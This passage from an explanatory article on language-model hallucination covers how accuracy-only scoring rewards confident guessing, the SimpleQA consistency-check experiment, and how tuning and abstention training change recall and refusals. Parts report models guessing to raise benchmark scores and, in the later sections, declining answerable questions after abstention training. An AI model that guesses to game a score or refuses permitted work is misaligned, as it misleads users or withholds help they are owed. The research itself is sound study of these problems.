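which is more than zero whenever the model has any chance at all. Even picking birthdays at random would earn between two and three points per thousand questions. There is no level of doubt at which honesty about it pays.

The same scoring also favours a confident tone. A grader who wants a date will give no credit for "some time in autumn", even if that is true and is all the model has good grounds to say. Guessing "September 30" scores better on average because it might be right.

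The remedy is to subtract points for errors. With a penalty L for a wrong answer and zero for abstaining, the expected score of a guess is p − L(1 − p). This is above zero when

p > L/(1 + L) = t

so t is the confidence above which a guess is worthwhile. With L = 3, t is 0.75. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = +0.2 from answering, while one that is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 and should abstain. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. A tester can create the same incentive by awarding t points for an abstention and nothing for an error.

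Penalties like this have a long history in human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose writing the penalty into each question, which they call an "open rubric". The right penalty depends on the use, because an invented capacity limit for a lift does more harm than an invented expansion of an acronym. Stating the rule lets the same model answer freely under one penalty and hold back under another, instead of having to guess how cautious the tester wants it to be.

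Few of the influential tests work this way. The preprint examined ten tests from popular leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which another language model grades answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with some factual errors scores 5 or 6.

Training can contain the same incentive directly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the checking script gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. (A later section covers training that rewards abstention instead.)

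### The SimpleQA experiment

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models on SimpleQA to see how scoring affects a method that reduces hallucination. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, including one about the years in which the Mexican politician Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

The method was a consistency check. The model answers a question twice, independently. It then sees both answers and judges whether they agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and if they don't, it abstains. This works because an invented date is likely to differ from one attempt to the next. (When OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong, although the prompt asked for a date only if it knew.)

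The results below are for prompts with no scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Correct | Correct with check | Wrong | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

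The check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers by about 30 points and its correct answers by 7 points. Most people would accept that tradeoff. But all four models score lower with the check on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy, so a developer who cares about the ranking has a reason to leave it out.

If each wrong answer loses a point, every model scores higher with the check, even when the prompt doesn't mention the penalty. Gemini's score rises from 0.43 to 0.52 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty in the prompt also changes how the models behave without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

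With the rule stated, the check helped all four models at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, it added only one or two points, and the method was different. The prompt there told the model always to answer, so when the two answers disagreed, the second step picked the better one instead of abstaining.

The models were much too confident when wrong answers carried a large penalty. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the check all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question. At a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence, yet the negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were correct. Telling a model the penalty is evidently not enough to make it abstain when it should if its confidence doesn't match its accuracy.

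The researchers also reran OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. When the prompt stated no rule, o4-mini was again slightly more accurate (20.6% to 16.0%) and again gave far more wrong answers. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate (21.8% to 20.2%). It stopped abstaining on about 62% of the questions but gained only about 6 points of accuracy, which suggests that fewer than one in ten of its extra guesses were right.

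GPT-5-mini also gives some reason for caution about the incentive argument. OpenAI released it even though it scored lower on accuracy than the older o4-mini, so developers don't always put accuracy scores first. The experiment shows that accuracy scoring penalises one way of reducing hallucination, but it does not measure how much such scoring shaped the models people use. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that stated penalties will not apply directly to everyday use, because users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

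### How a model decides whether it knows

Researchers at Anthropic have examined what happens inside a tuned model when it answers or abstains. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues replaced part of the network of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, with a more readable approximation. This approximation is made of "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced how the features affect one another.

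"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that, when Claude 3.5 Haiku converses with a user, features that lead to a refusal are active by default. When the prompt contains a familiar name, other features that respond to known people suppress the refusal. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features, the model answered that Batkin played chess. This intervention is evidence that the features help cause the answer, though the method relies on an approximation of the network and gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

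The default refusal fits the point that a tuned model can abstain where a base model would fill in a name or a date. It also suggests how abstention fails. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous 2012 paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name was probably familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model could not recall what he had written. A model that answers because it recognises a name, even when it cannot recall the fact requested, will make confident mistakes about the lesser-known details of well-known people.

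## Does instruction tuning make a model more or less accurate?

Instruction tuning can raise a model's accuracy in one respect and lower it in another. It may change which facts the model can recall, which of its possible answers it gives (including whether it abstains), and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers measure these changes by comparing a base model with its tuned version. Outsiders can't do this with most leading commercial models because the developers keep the base versions private, so much of the evidence comes from older or smaller models.

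### InstructGPT and common misconceptions

OpenAI made such a comparison in 2022, when it turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions, such as "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" A model that always answered "I have no comment" would never say anything false, so the test has two scores: the share of answers that are true, and the share that are both true and informative. These are the results for the largest models, which had 175 billion parameters:

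| Model | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base model) | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| After imitation training | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| After preference training | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| After preference training mixed with more pretraining (InstructGPT) | 71.2% | 68.9% |

Imitation training nearly doubled the share of true answers, but almost all of the additional true answers were uninformative. Preference training produced the large gain in useful answers. Raters' rankings contain little new information about topics such as heart attacks, so the correct answers were probably already in GPT-3's weights. GPT-3 repeated misconceptions because they are common in web text, and preference training made other answers more likely.

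Other language models graded the answers for these figures. In human grading, the improvement was "small but significant", according to Ouyang and colleagues, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

Tuning also made the model better at following an instruction to be cautious. One version of the prompt instructed the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. With this prompt, 94.4% of the preference-trained model's answers were true, but only 58.8% were both true and informative. The figures for GPT-3 were 43.8% and 24.2%.

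Preference training helped with misconceptions but seems to have brought back some invented content. On tasks such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3, but a chart in the paper shows an even lower rate after imitation training alone.

Preference training also hurt reading comprehension. On SQuADv2, a test of answering questions from a passage and recognising when the passage has no answer, GPT-3 scored 64.3 and the preference-trained model scored 43.7. Ouyang and colleagues called this kind of loss an "alignment tax". Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the preference training raised the score to 59.9.

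Some of InstructGPT's caution was just hedging. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin, GPT-3 replied that the cannonball would bounce off and that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed several possibilities, including the obvious one, that the pumpkin would be obliterated. OpenAI had told its labelers to reward humility about uncertain matters, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned this preference too well. InstructGPT's answer is less false than GPT-3's, but hedging does not mean the model knows more.

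### GPT-4 before and after tuning

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found a similar split between what the model could recall and what it said. On TruthfulQA, the base version of GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the tuned version was much better. OpenAI did not check whether the tuning data contained questions from the test. On multiple-choice exam questions, however, the base and tuned versions did equally well on average.

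The exam result suggests that tuning did not change GPT-4's knowledge much. But recognising the right answer among four options is easier than producing it unaided, so a multiple-choice test could miss a loss of recall that would show up in open-ended questions.

Calibration did get worse after tuning. OpenAI used a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to measure the probability each model gave to options A, B, C and D. It grouped these probabilities into bins and plotted each bin against the share of its options that were correct. The base model's points lay close to the diagonal line that marks perfect calibration, while the tuned model's points were clearly off it.

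A likely reason is that reinforcement learning rewards answers differently from pretraining. Suppose a base model gives option A a probability of 70% and option B 30%, and these are the true odds. If the model earns one point for a correct answer, always choosing A earns 0.7 points on average. Choosing each option as often as its probability suggests earns

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, even though A is right only 70% of the time. The next-token penalty in pretraining does not do this, because it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies.

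On this account, a model can lose calibration without losing any accuracy. It still picks A, but its probabilities no longer show how uncertain that choice was. This matters to anyone who uses the probabilities to decide which answers to check, but much less to someone who only reads the answer.

The problem also appears in models later than GPT-4. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) plotted similar curves for them and found the worst calibration after direct preference optimization, a method that trains on preferences without a separate reward model. One response is to correct the tuned model's confidence afterwards without changing its weights. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base model to do this. The correction makes the stated confidence more reliable, but the answers may still be wrong.

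### What happens when tuning teaches new facts

Imitation training may also teach a model to make things up. Suppose a labeler writes an example answer with the correct birthday of an obscure politician, and the base model has no record of that date. Training then rewards the model for producing a date that its existing knowledge doesn't support. The model might learn that birthday, but it might also learn to produce a date whenever it is asked for a birthday, even if the date is a guess.

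Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. They needed to find out which facts the model already had. For each question, they used ten prompts with different worked examples. They recorded the model's top answer to each prompt (the one it gives when the software always picks the likeliest token) and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

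| Category | Rule | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Top answer always correct | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | Top answer sometimes correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | Top answer never correct, but some samples are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers correct | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

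The researchers trained copies of the model on sets of questions and answers of the same size but with different proportions of unknown facts. They then tested each copy on questions about facts that its training had not covered.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on the test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when the model could reproduce most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the training set hardly changed the score. After 50 passes, the model could reproduce every answer in the training set, but its accuracy on the test questions had fallen. It fell further when the training set contained more unknown facts.

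A straight line fits the pattern fairly well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown examples that it has learned. Raising U by 0.1 lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. The effect was smaller but still present for kinds of question that were absent from training (the coefficients were 3.2 for K and −3.0 for U). So learning the location of an unfamiliar place can cause errors about who founded an unrelated company.

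The researchers trained the most extreme copy only on unknown facts. When they stopped training at the best point, it correctly answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions, which are those where the base model's top answer had been right under all ten prompts. After 50 passes through the training data, it answered 55.8% of them correctly.

Tuning on the right examples improved accuracy instead. Copies trained only on maybe-known facts got 69.9% of the maybe-known test questions right, compared with 60.1% for copies trained only on highly known facts. Both groups did about equally well on the highly known questions. The training sets did not contain the tested facts, so the extra ten or so points came from better use of knowledge already in the weights. This is good evidence that tuning can improve recall without adding knowledge.

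Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know" in a training set that was half known and half unknown. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Overall, it was right on about 36% of all questions and wrong on about 22%, compared with 43% and 57% when trained on the original answers. Further training no longer reduced its accuracy on the questions it answered.

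This fits another result they cite, from Kang and colleagues (2024). When a tuned model lacks the answer to a question, it tends to imitate the answers given for unfamiliar examples in its training data. If those were specific dates and names, it produces a specific date or name. Overgeneralisation is another possible mechanism. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding that a newly learned answer also becomes more probable in contexts where it is irrelevant.

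The experiment covers a single model and short answers, and 50 passes is a lot. Ghosh and colleagues used three passes in their instruction-tuning experiments, and OpenAI used two for the models that went on to InstructGPT's preference training. In practice, then, the harm is probably closer to what Gekhman and colleagues saw at the best stopping point, where it was about zero. Developers have taken the risk seriously anyway. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta tried to keep the tuning examples for Llama 3 in line with what the model had learned in pretraining. (FLAME, a 2024 method that the next section covers, applies the same principle to long answers.)

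### The "instruction tax"

Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, report that some newer models lose a lot of recall during tuning. They found this while preparing for a competition in which a language model fills in a database from memory. The rules allow models of up to 32 billion parameters and forbid retrieval and fine-tuning. The model must give the areas of places, the capacities of venues, the neighbours of countries, the stock exchanges where companies trade, the cities where people died and the winners of awards. A number counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference answer.

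To choose a model, Khalil and Mourad took 100 questions about areas and worded each one in several ways, such as "The area of X is" and "X covers an area of". The model completed each sentence between 8 and 12 times, and its most frequent answer counted as its vote. They also recorded how often the correct area appeared at least once among the samples, which they called the ceiling because no method of choosing among the samples could do better.

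They gave base models and their tuned versions the same sentences to complete, and also put the questions to the tuned versions through the normal chat format:

| Model | Base | Tuned, same sentences | Tuned, chat | Ceiling, base to tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.95 to 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.84 to 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 to 0.77 |
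| Mistral Nemo | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.90 to 0.87 |

Google's Gemma 3 27B lost about 30 points after instruction tuning. The prompt format can't explain the drop, because the tuned version scored almost the same in both formats. Gemma 2 27B, the previous generation at the same size, lost only 8 points, which could easily be chance with 100 questions.

For the competition itself, Khalil and Mourad used the base version of Gemma 3 27B and gave it text to complete rather than questions. The text stated the areas of places such as Lake Victoria and Lake Constance in a few complete sentences, then ended with a sentence about Vygozero, a Russian lake, that stopped just before the number.

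The researchers sampled 64 to 256 continuations per item from the base model and kept only answers that recurred often enough. If none did, the system returned an empty answer, which earned full marks when no answer existed, such as when the question asked for the city where a living person had died. This system scored 0.684 on the official test, while their best system for the tuned version of the same model scored 0.568 through its chat interface, even with detailed instructions, worked examples and an additional check of every candidate answer.

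Only part of the 0.116 difference is due to tuning, because the two systems also used different prompts and different methods of choosing answers. When Khalil and Mourad ran the completion system on both versions, changing only the weights, the gap was 0.085. It was also 0.085 for Gemma 3 12B, but only 0.016 for Mistral Nemo and zero for Gemma 2 27B. The loss from tuning therefore depends on the particular tuning run.

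The loss also varied with the kind of fact. The chat system scored 0.617 on areas, compared with 0.820 for the base system, and 0.160 on venue capacities, compared with 0.316. On neighbouring countries the two systems were close, at 0.946 and 0.958. Tuning may mostly disturb weakly stored facts, since borders appear in a great many documents and the capacity of a minor stadium in very few. But exact numbers are also harder to get right than names, and the study doesn't separate these explanations.

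Training models to reason at length did not help. Mistral's reasoning model, Magistral Small, scored 0.61 on the area questions in chat, while the company's ordinary model, Mistral Small 3.2, scored 0.72. The reasoning and ordinary versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B tied at 0.43. In the full competition, both reasoning models scored lower than their ordinary counterparts. This is not surprising, since recalling the area of a lake such as Vygozero takes little reasoning. Khalil and Mourad had no base versions of these models to compare, so the results show only the effect of reasoning training, not of tuning as a whole.

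### Did the tuned models forget?

Khalil and Mourad's results show that correct answers became rarer in the tuned version of Gemma 3 27B. This could happen even if the facts are still in the weights, so the falling ceiling doesn't show that the model "forgot facts it learned", as they conclude.

The ceiling depends on very few samples. If a model has a 5% chance of giving the right area in each sample, the chance that all ten samples miss it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That fact would usually be counted as lost, even though a thousand samples would almost certainly include it.

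Tuning can also lower the ceiling just by concentrating probability on the model's most likely answer, as the example with options A and B suggests. Suppose a base model gives a wrong area 60% of the time and the right one 20% of the time. The right one will appear at least once in ten samples about 89% of the time. If tuning shifts probability to the wrong answer and leaves the right one with 2%, that figure drops to 18%. The drop occurs even though the model has lost no knowledge and its most frequent answer is wrong both before and after tuning.

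Greater decisiveness can't fully explain the result for Gemma 3, because it doesn't change which answer the model ranks first. The share of questions on which the top-ranked answer was correct fell from 0.88 to 0.59, so tuning must have moved a wrong answer ahead of the right one on many questions. That is a loss for users, whether or not the model still stores the right answers.

Training the tuned model briefly on other areas would help show whether it still stores the facts it can no longer recall. If it then recovered those facts, it had stored them all along. Khalil and Mourad could not run this test on their entry because the competition banned fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues' results on maybe-known facts make some recovery seem plausible, because in their experiments the choice of training examples changed the model's accuracy on facts that the examples did not contain.

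The scores in the area test are also a little too high, because Khalil and Mourad chose each model's best wording using the same 100 questions and reported only that score. This helps a model more if its results vary a lot between wordings. The researchers acknowledge the problem and recommend using the scores only to rank models. This bias is unlikely to have produced a gap of 30 points, and the official test, which used separate questions, also found a gap for Gemma 3. The bigger limitation is that all of these models are small by the standards of 2026, so we can't assume that a leading commercial model has lost a third of its areas.

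### Style or knowledge?

Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it a style and format for talking to users. Their evidence was LIMA, a competitive assistant they made by tuning a base model on only about 1,000 carefully chosen examples. A thousand examples can't contain much of what an assistant needs to know, so the model must have learned most of it in pretraining.

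Ghosh and colleagues tested a version of this idea token by token. They had a tuned model write an answer, then gave the base model the same text up to each point and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model chose next. They did this for two methods of imitation training, one that adjusts all the weights and another, LoRA, that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

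After LoRA training, the model mostly chose the same tokens as the base model would have. The differences were concentrated at the beginnings of sentences and in words such as "However" and "typically", as one would expect if tuning changes style. After full training, the differences were larger and spread throughout the sentences. GPT-4 also rated a LoRA model trained on 1,000 examples as more factual than a fully trained model that had 326 times as many.

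Ghosh and colleagues attribute the errors after full training to borrowing from the tuning data. About 81% of the words at the points where the two models differed most also appeared in that data. However, a set of 52,000 examples contains most common words anyway, which weakens this evidence.

Zhou and colleagues seem right about where a model's knowledge comes from, but they understate how tuning can affect it afterwards. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the choice of examples changed accuracy on maybe-known facts by ten points, even though the answer format stayed the same. In Khalil and Mourad's experiment, a fixed prompt removed most differences in style, but Gemma 3 still gave far fewer correct areas after tuning.

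Neither study implies that more tuning is always worse. Ghosh and colleagues found that Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 7B outperformed every version they tuned themselves, including the LoRA ones. Meta's training was more elaborate, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest that its preference training or better data made the difference. They also found that tuning changed token choices less in larger models than in smaller ones, which is a reason to expect a smaller loss in the largest models, although Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 3 12B both lost 0.085.

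## Can a model be trained to be accurate or to admit ignorance?

Training can greatly reduce a model's false statements, mostly by getting it to assert less rather than by giving it more knowledge. The methods below change only the training, and the finished model still answers without consulting outside sources.

### Training on what the model already knows

Training a model on more accurate answers can make it less accurate. *Flame* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found this when training Llama 2 7B to write biographies. The paper scored the biographies with FActScore, which splits a text into single claims and gives the percentage that a reference source supports. The base model scored 39.1 unaided and 55.4 when it could read retrieved documents. A copy trained on the biographies written with documents scored only 35.7 when it worked without them, while a copy trained on the base model's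 unaided biographies scored 37.9.

Preference training on the same material hurt accuracy far more. When the researchers trained the model to prefer biographies written with documents over its own, its score fell to 23.5, with about 35 wrong claims per biography. When they instead used FActScore to choose between pairs of the model's own biographies, the score rose to 41.6. They attribute the drop to facts in the document-based biographies that the model didn't have, which matches what Gekhman and colleagues found with short answers.

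Training on answers written by people carries the same risk. Training Llama 2 70B to imitate 3,200 such answers lowered its biography score from 53.1 to 44.7, and ordinary preference training lowered it further, to 42.3. In the preference training, the model itself judged which answers followed instructions best, and it favoured long, detailed ones. Its responses to general requests became 64% longer, and its biographies gained an average of 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 wrong ones. Presumably, longer biographies include more facts that the model has learned less reliably.

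Lin and colleagues' method, FLAME, changes both stages, but only for requests that call for facts. A model identifies these requests, which include a brief history of coffee but not a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For each factual request, the base model writes ten answers, guided by five human examples, and these replace the human answer in the imitation stage.

In the preference stage, the model writes four answers to each request. Some preference pairs still reward following the instruction. For factual requests, the researchers add pairs that compare the answer with the largest share of correct claims to the one with the smallest. They drop a pair if its answers differ too much in how well they follow the instruction, so the comparison is mainly about facts.

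| Training of Llama 2 70B | Biography score | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Win rate on general requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, both stages | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50% (baseline) |
| Standard imitation, then preferences for facts only | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME, both stages | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

FLAME removed about one wrong claim in five without losing correct ones, and a GPT-4 judge rated its general answers as good as the baseline's. Training on factual preferences alone removed more errors, but it also reduced correct claims and helpfulness. FLAME recovered only about half of the accuracy lost in standard tuning, and its biographies still contained more wrong claims than right ones. Some of its gain came from saying less about obscure people. For example, the standard model wrote a detailed biography of the little-known Marianne McAndrew that was full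 of mistakes, while the FLAME model wrote a fairly short one.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

A model can also learn to decline to answer. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) have the base model answer each training question once, then put the question in a "certain" set if the answer matches the reference and an "uncertain" set if it doesn't. The main version keeps every training answer and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to the end, depending on the set. A variant called R-Tuning-R replaces the answer to each uncertain question with an expression of uncertainty. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) cites the method's broad adoption as a reason for using it.

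The main version keeps the correct answers to questions the model got wrong, so it still trains the model to write facts it may not know. R-Tuning-R avoids this but gives fewer correct answers. On ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions such as which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of, an ordinarily tuned LLaMA-13B got 665 of every 1,000 questions right and 335 wrong. The R-Tuning-R version answered only 440, getting 383 right and 57 wrong. It made 278 fewer errors but also gave 282 fewer correct answers. Declining at random would have lost two correct answers for each error avoided, so the model was selective, but losing roughly one for each is still a large loss.

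The sorting step is also crude, because one attempt can't show whether the model knew the answer or guessed it. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing will put about a quarter of the questions in the "certain" set. Zhang and colleagues also asked each question ten times and measured how much the answers varied, which generally ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably.

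A model also makes a factual error if it refuses a question by saying that nobody knows the answer when the answer is known. When asked where the French architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, the R-Tuning-R model replied that it was impossible to know, although he died in Paris. The model had learned from a list of 16 stock phrases, including several to the effect that nobody knows the answer.

### Rewarding answers that contain no errors

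Both of these methods prepare a fixed set of training answers in advance. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use reinforcement learning, which scores new answers as the model changes. They call their score a binary retrieval-augmented reward. To prepare for training, they select real user requests that call for checkable facts, and for each one they save up to ten relevant web pages. Training then repeats these steps:

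1. The model writes a group of answers to a request from its own weights.
2. For each answer, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages.
3. A second model, Qwen3-32B, reads the request, the answer and the passages, and looks for contradictions.
4. The whole answer earns one point if the checker finds no contradiction, and zero if it finds any.
5. Training makes the answers that beat their group's average more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

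This method uses retrieval only to grade answers during training. The finished model has no documents to consult, unlike systems that retrieve them when they answer.

An answer with nine true claims and one false one earns zero. A score based on the share of correct claims would give it 0.9, and the model could raise that to 0.95 by adding ten trivial truths. With the binary reward, such padding gains nothing, and the model has to remove or correct the false claim. "I don't know" contradicts no document, so it earns a full point, whereas the usual reward for checkable answers gives it zero. (A false claim also earns the point if the saved pages happen not to cover it, which is a gap in the method.)

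The drift penalty stops the model from always saying "I don't know". Correct answers and refusals earn the same reward, so the model can earn it with the least change to its behaviour by still answering when it is confident and declining otherwise. When Chen and colleagues set the penalty too low, the model learned to write very short answers with little content.

They trained Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. Across two tests of long answers, the average share of wrong claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. Trimming the text at random would have removed many more of the correct claims. Training the same model to score well on general quality instead raised the average share of wrong claims to 65.4%, which fits Lin and colleagues' finding about the preference for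 detail.

On short questions, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA, a test of facts about people, places and works, and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. The abstract lists these drops as 44.4% and 21.7% fewer wrong answers, but those figures are percentage points. The relative reductions are 62% and 43%.

General skills changed little, with the average over ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding rising from 61.6 to 62.2. The AlpacaEval score slipped from 54.7 to 53.9, while a version trained on the share of supported claims fell to 42.2. The researchers also used these skill tests to decide when to stop training, so the results are not a fully independent check. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, lost half a point on average.

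### Fewer errors without more knowledge

The PopQA result shows that a falling error count can easily mislead. The table below converts the published percentages to counts per 1,000 questions. The middle row is a hypothetical comparison in which the original model declines as many questions as the trained one but chooses them at random.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
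| Qwen3-8B before training | 204 | 712 | 84 | 22.3% |
| Same model, declining at random | 100 | 348 | 552 | 22.3% |
| After training with the binary reward | 180 | 268 | 552 | 40.2% |

A model that declines half of all questions at random halves its number of wrong answers. It also halves its number of right answers, and its accuracy when answering (correct answers as a share of questions attempted) doesn't change. If a developer published only the number of wrong answers, this would look like excellent progress.

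A score that subtracts a point for each error, as in the theory of error penalties, does not reveal it. The score rises from −508 to −248 because this model is wrong more often than right, so even declining questions at random would raise its score on average. The trained model scores −88, still below the 0 it would get by declining every question.

The trained model declined selectively, avoiding 444 errors while giving up only 24 correct answers. But when Chen and colleagues required it to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training. The model had learned which answers to withhold but almost nothing new about the subjects of the questions.

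### Why reinforcement learning can reduce refusal

Other forms of reinforcement learning make models less likely to admit ignorance. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on competition mathematics problems that all had solutions, rewarding only correct answers. They then tested the models on problems with no determinate answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was instructed to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, declined 30% of one such set before training and 8% afterwards.

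In one example, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, so the erased number is 7. Without the words "starting with 1", the problem has many solutions. A model trained only on solvable problems made up the assumption that there were 18 numbers and answered 37, which is correct under that assumption.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 85% of the same test set. Its accuracy on solvable problems fell from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on a set of competition problems. For a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, behavior barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training set.

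The same model also declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, although its training contained only mathematics. The researchers take this as evidence that it had learned the limits of its knowledge. That conclusion seems too strong, because all five of their tests with answerable questions were mathematical, and a model that had started to decline most questions outside mathematics would have had the same 99% result.

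A 2026 study measured both sides. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable problems. For an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, and a correct explanation of what was missing earned another 0.7. For an answerable one, a correct answer earned a point and a needless "I don't know" lost one. They also trained versions without the unanswerable problems and without the penalty:

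| Training | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unanswerable problems | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| With them, no penalty for needless refusal | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| With them and the penalty | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

The top row agrees with the earlier finding that a model trained without unanswerable problems almost never refuses. In the other two rows, the model does refuse, but it also declines some answerable questions. The share of answerable questions it declines differs clearly between these two rows, although accuracy when answering, which was enough to identify the random decliner, is 72% in both.

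The reward that Liang and colleagues use also favors guessing when a problem is solvable but too hard for the model, because a wrong answer earns zero and "I don't know" loses a point. This teaches the model to spot faulty questions, but not to admit when it can't answer a valid one.

### The cost of declining too much

To train a model to admit ignorance, the reward has to rank "I don't know" above a wrong answer on ordinary questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable value, a, for declining. As with the error penalties discussed earlier, guessing is then worthwhile only if the model's confidence is above a threshold. The threshold is (1 + a)/2, which is 50% when a is 0 and 75% when a is 0.5.

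In practice, a model may not apply the threshold question by question. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and a penalty of λ for a wrong answer. The model got 70.1% of the training problems right at the start. Averaged over all of them, answering and declining pay the same when

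λ = p/(1 − p) = 0.701/0.299 ≈ 2.3

The model kept answering when the penalty was about 1.25 times this large. When the penalty was about four times as large, it ended up declining nearly every problem, including most of those it could solve. With a penalty of that size, answering should be worthwhile only above about 90% confidence, but a model that followed this rule would still answer the problems it almost always gets right.

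This may happen because an update on one problem also changes the model's behaviour on others. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this in a separate task with logic puzzles, where early updates shifted the model's verdict on all the puzzles almost equally. If the same happens with refusals, every hard problem that teaches the model to say "I don't know" also makes it more likely to say so on easy ones. They tested only a few penalties on one small model, so the exact tipping point may differ for other models.

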